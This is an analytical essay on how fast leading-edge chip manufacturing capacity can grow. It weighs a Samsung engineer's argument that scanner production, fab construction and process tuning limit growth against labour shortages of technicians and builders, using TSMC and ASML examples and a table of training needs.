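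High pay can therefore attract a pipefitter or an electrician from another project within weeks, but it cannot quickly produce someone who has already started up a leading-edge fab. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) write in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that TSMC has a limited number of Taiwanese engineers who can do that abroad. They think this limit could have made a proposed fab in the United Arab Emirates interfere with the company's plans for Arizona, although the talks reportedly collapsed over who would control the site.

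In 1996 TSMC decided to build its first American fab, WaferTech, in Washington State, and the project taught it how much experience matters. Its managers had expected costs close to those in Taiwan. According to Patel and colleagues, the company had to send a senior executive to stabilize the project, and the fab took four years to reach normal operation.

TSMC's Arizona project has gone better. Early in production, the share of working chips there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. This was partly because engineers in Taiwan had already spent more than two years perfecting the process, and partly because the first chips were small and easy to make. TSMC also brought in contractors who had built its fabs in Taiwan.

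If fabs offered higher pay to hire machinists and technicians away from the companies that make parts for their tools, those tools would arrive later. ASML had a gross margin of 57.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so it could match almost any offer, but many of its suppliers presumably could not unless ASML paid them more.

### The case that technicians are not the constraint

The Samsung engineer is optimistic about labor but pessimistic about growth. Even with capable humanoid robots, and with AI doing all office work, the engineer expects the growth rate of leading-edge capacity to rise by only 20 to 30 percent, from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent.

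The argument is that spending more on training should end any shortage of technicians, because they can learn quickly. The engineer cites a projection that 39 percent of technician jobs could remain vacant by 2030, but this seems to be a misreading. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that technicians would make up 39 percent of the missing workers and that only 20 percent of technician openings would go unfilled, which strengthens the engineer's case.

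The engineer doubts that robots would add much, because leading-edge fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. Specialized machines are more reliable than humanoids and do not contaminate the cleanroom. Chipmakers would test a robot for months before trusting it, because fitting the wrong seal could cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 percent, mainly by reducing waste.

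On this view, the time it takes to make scanners, build fabs and improve production limits growth. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Some faults appear only after equipment has run for weeks, or when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Engineers typically spend one or two years getting a new process to work well, and the engineer thinks better simulations could not replace most of the trials this takes.

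The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV scanners as about 65 per quarter in one place and 65 per year in another. ASML's stated capacity for 2026 shows that the yearly figure is right. The mistake does not undermine the argument, because the lower output makes scanners look even scarcer.

ASML's plans are a greater problem for the engineer's range. By the estimate above, they would raise growth in the number of EUV scanners to 18 percent in 2026 and 22 percent in 2028, even without robots or an AI that can do all office work. The 2028 figure is above the engineer's range, so 18 percent can no longer serve as an upper limit. Still, 22 percent is far from an explosion, and scanners do not make chips until the rest of the fab is ready.

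The claim about technicians also depends on slow growth. If 61 percent of the world's roughly 160,000 permanent staff are technicians and operators, there are about 98,000 of them.

| Annual growth in capacity | New technicians and operators in the first year | Share with less than a year's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14,000 | 12% |
| 18% | 18,000 | 15% |
| 26% (doubling every three years) | 25,000 | 21% |
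| 100% (doubling every year) | 98,000 | 50% |

These figures don't account for people who leave. Colleges and chipmakers could surely train 18,000 people a year worldwide, and probably 25,000. With yearly doubling, they would have to train 98,000 in the first year and about 390,000 in the third. Ten-week courses could prepare people for the routine jobs, but half the workforce would be new at any time, and diagnosing difficult faults would still take experienced technicians. If toolmakers ended the shortage of scanners, a shortage of these technicians might well be the next limit.

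The engineer hardly mentions construction workers and treats building as a series of steps that take time, such as waiting for concrete or good weather, rather than as work that needs people. This omission matters little at 14 to 18 percent growth, but a great deal if the industry needs 1.5 million builders before it can begin doubling every year.

People who expect faster growth can also object that most of the engineer's examples are delays, which don't get longer as the industry builds more fabs. Concrete takes a month to harden whether there are ten fabs or a thousand. They can add that robots could do more outside fabs than inside them, by assembling scanners, making parts for ASML's suppliers and installing pipes. The engineer would probably answer that robots will learn such precise work last, and that each supplier has to expand before its customers can.

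The engineer names several developments that would justify a change of mind. One is AI helping ASML raise production from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plan would raise production to about 110 a year in that time. If production kept growing by 30 percent a year, it would pass 200 in 2031.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. The engineer asks what AI could do over the next decade but estimates its effect over only two or three years. Nearly all the chips made in that time will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction, with scanners that chipmakers have already ordered, so the effect is almost certain to be small. Even if capacity grew 18.2 percent a year for ten years, it would rise only about fivefold, compared with almost fourfold at 14 percent and tenfold at 26 percent.
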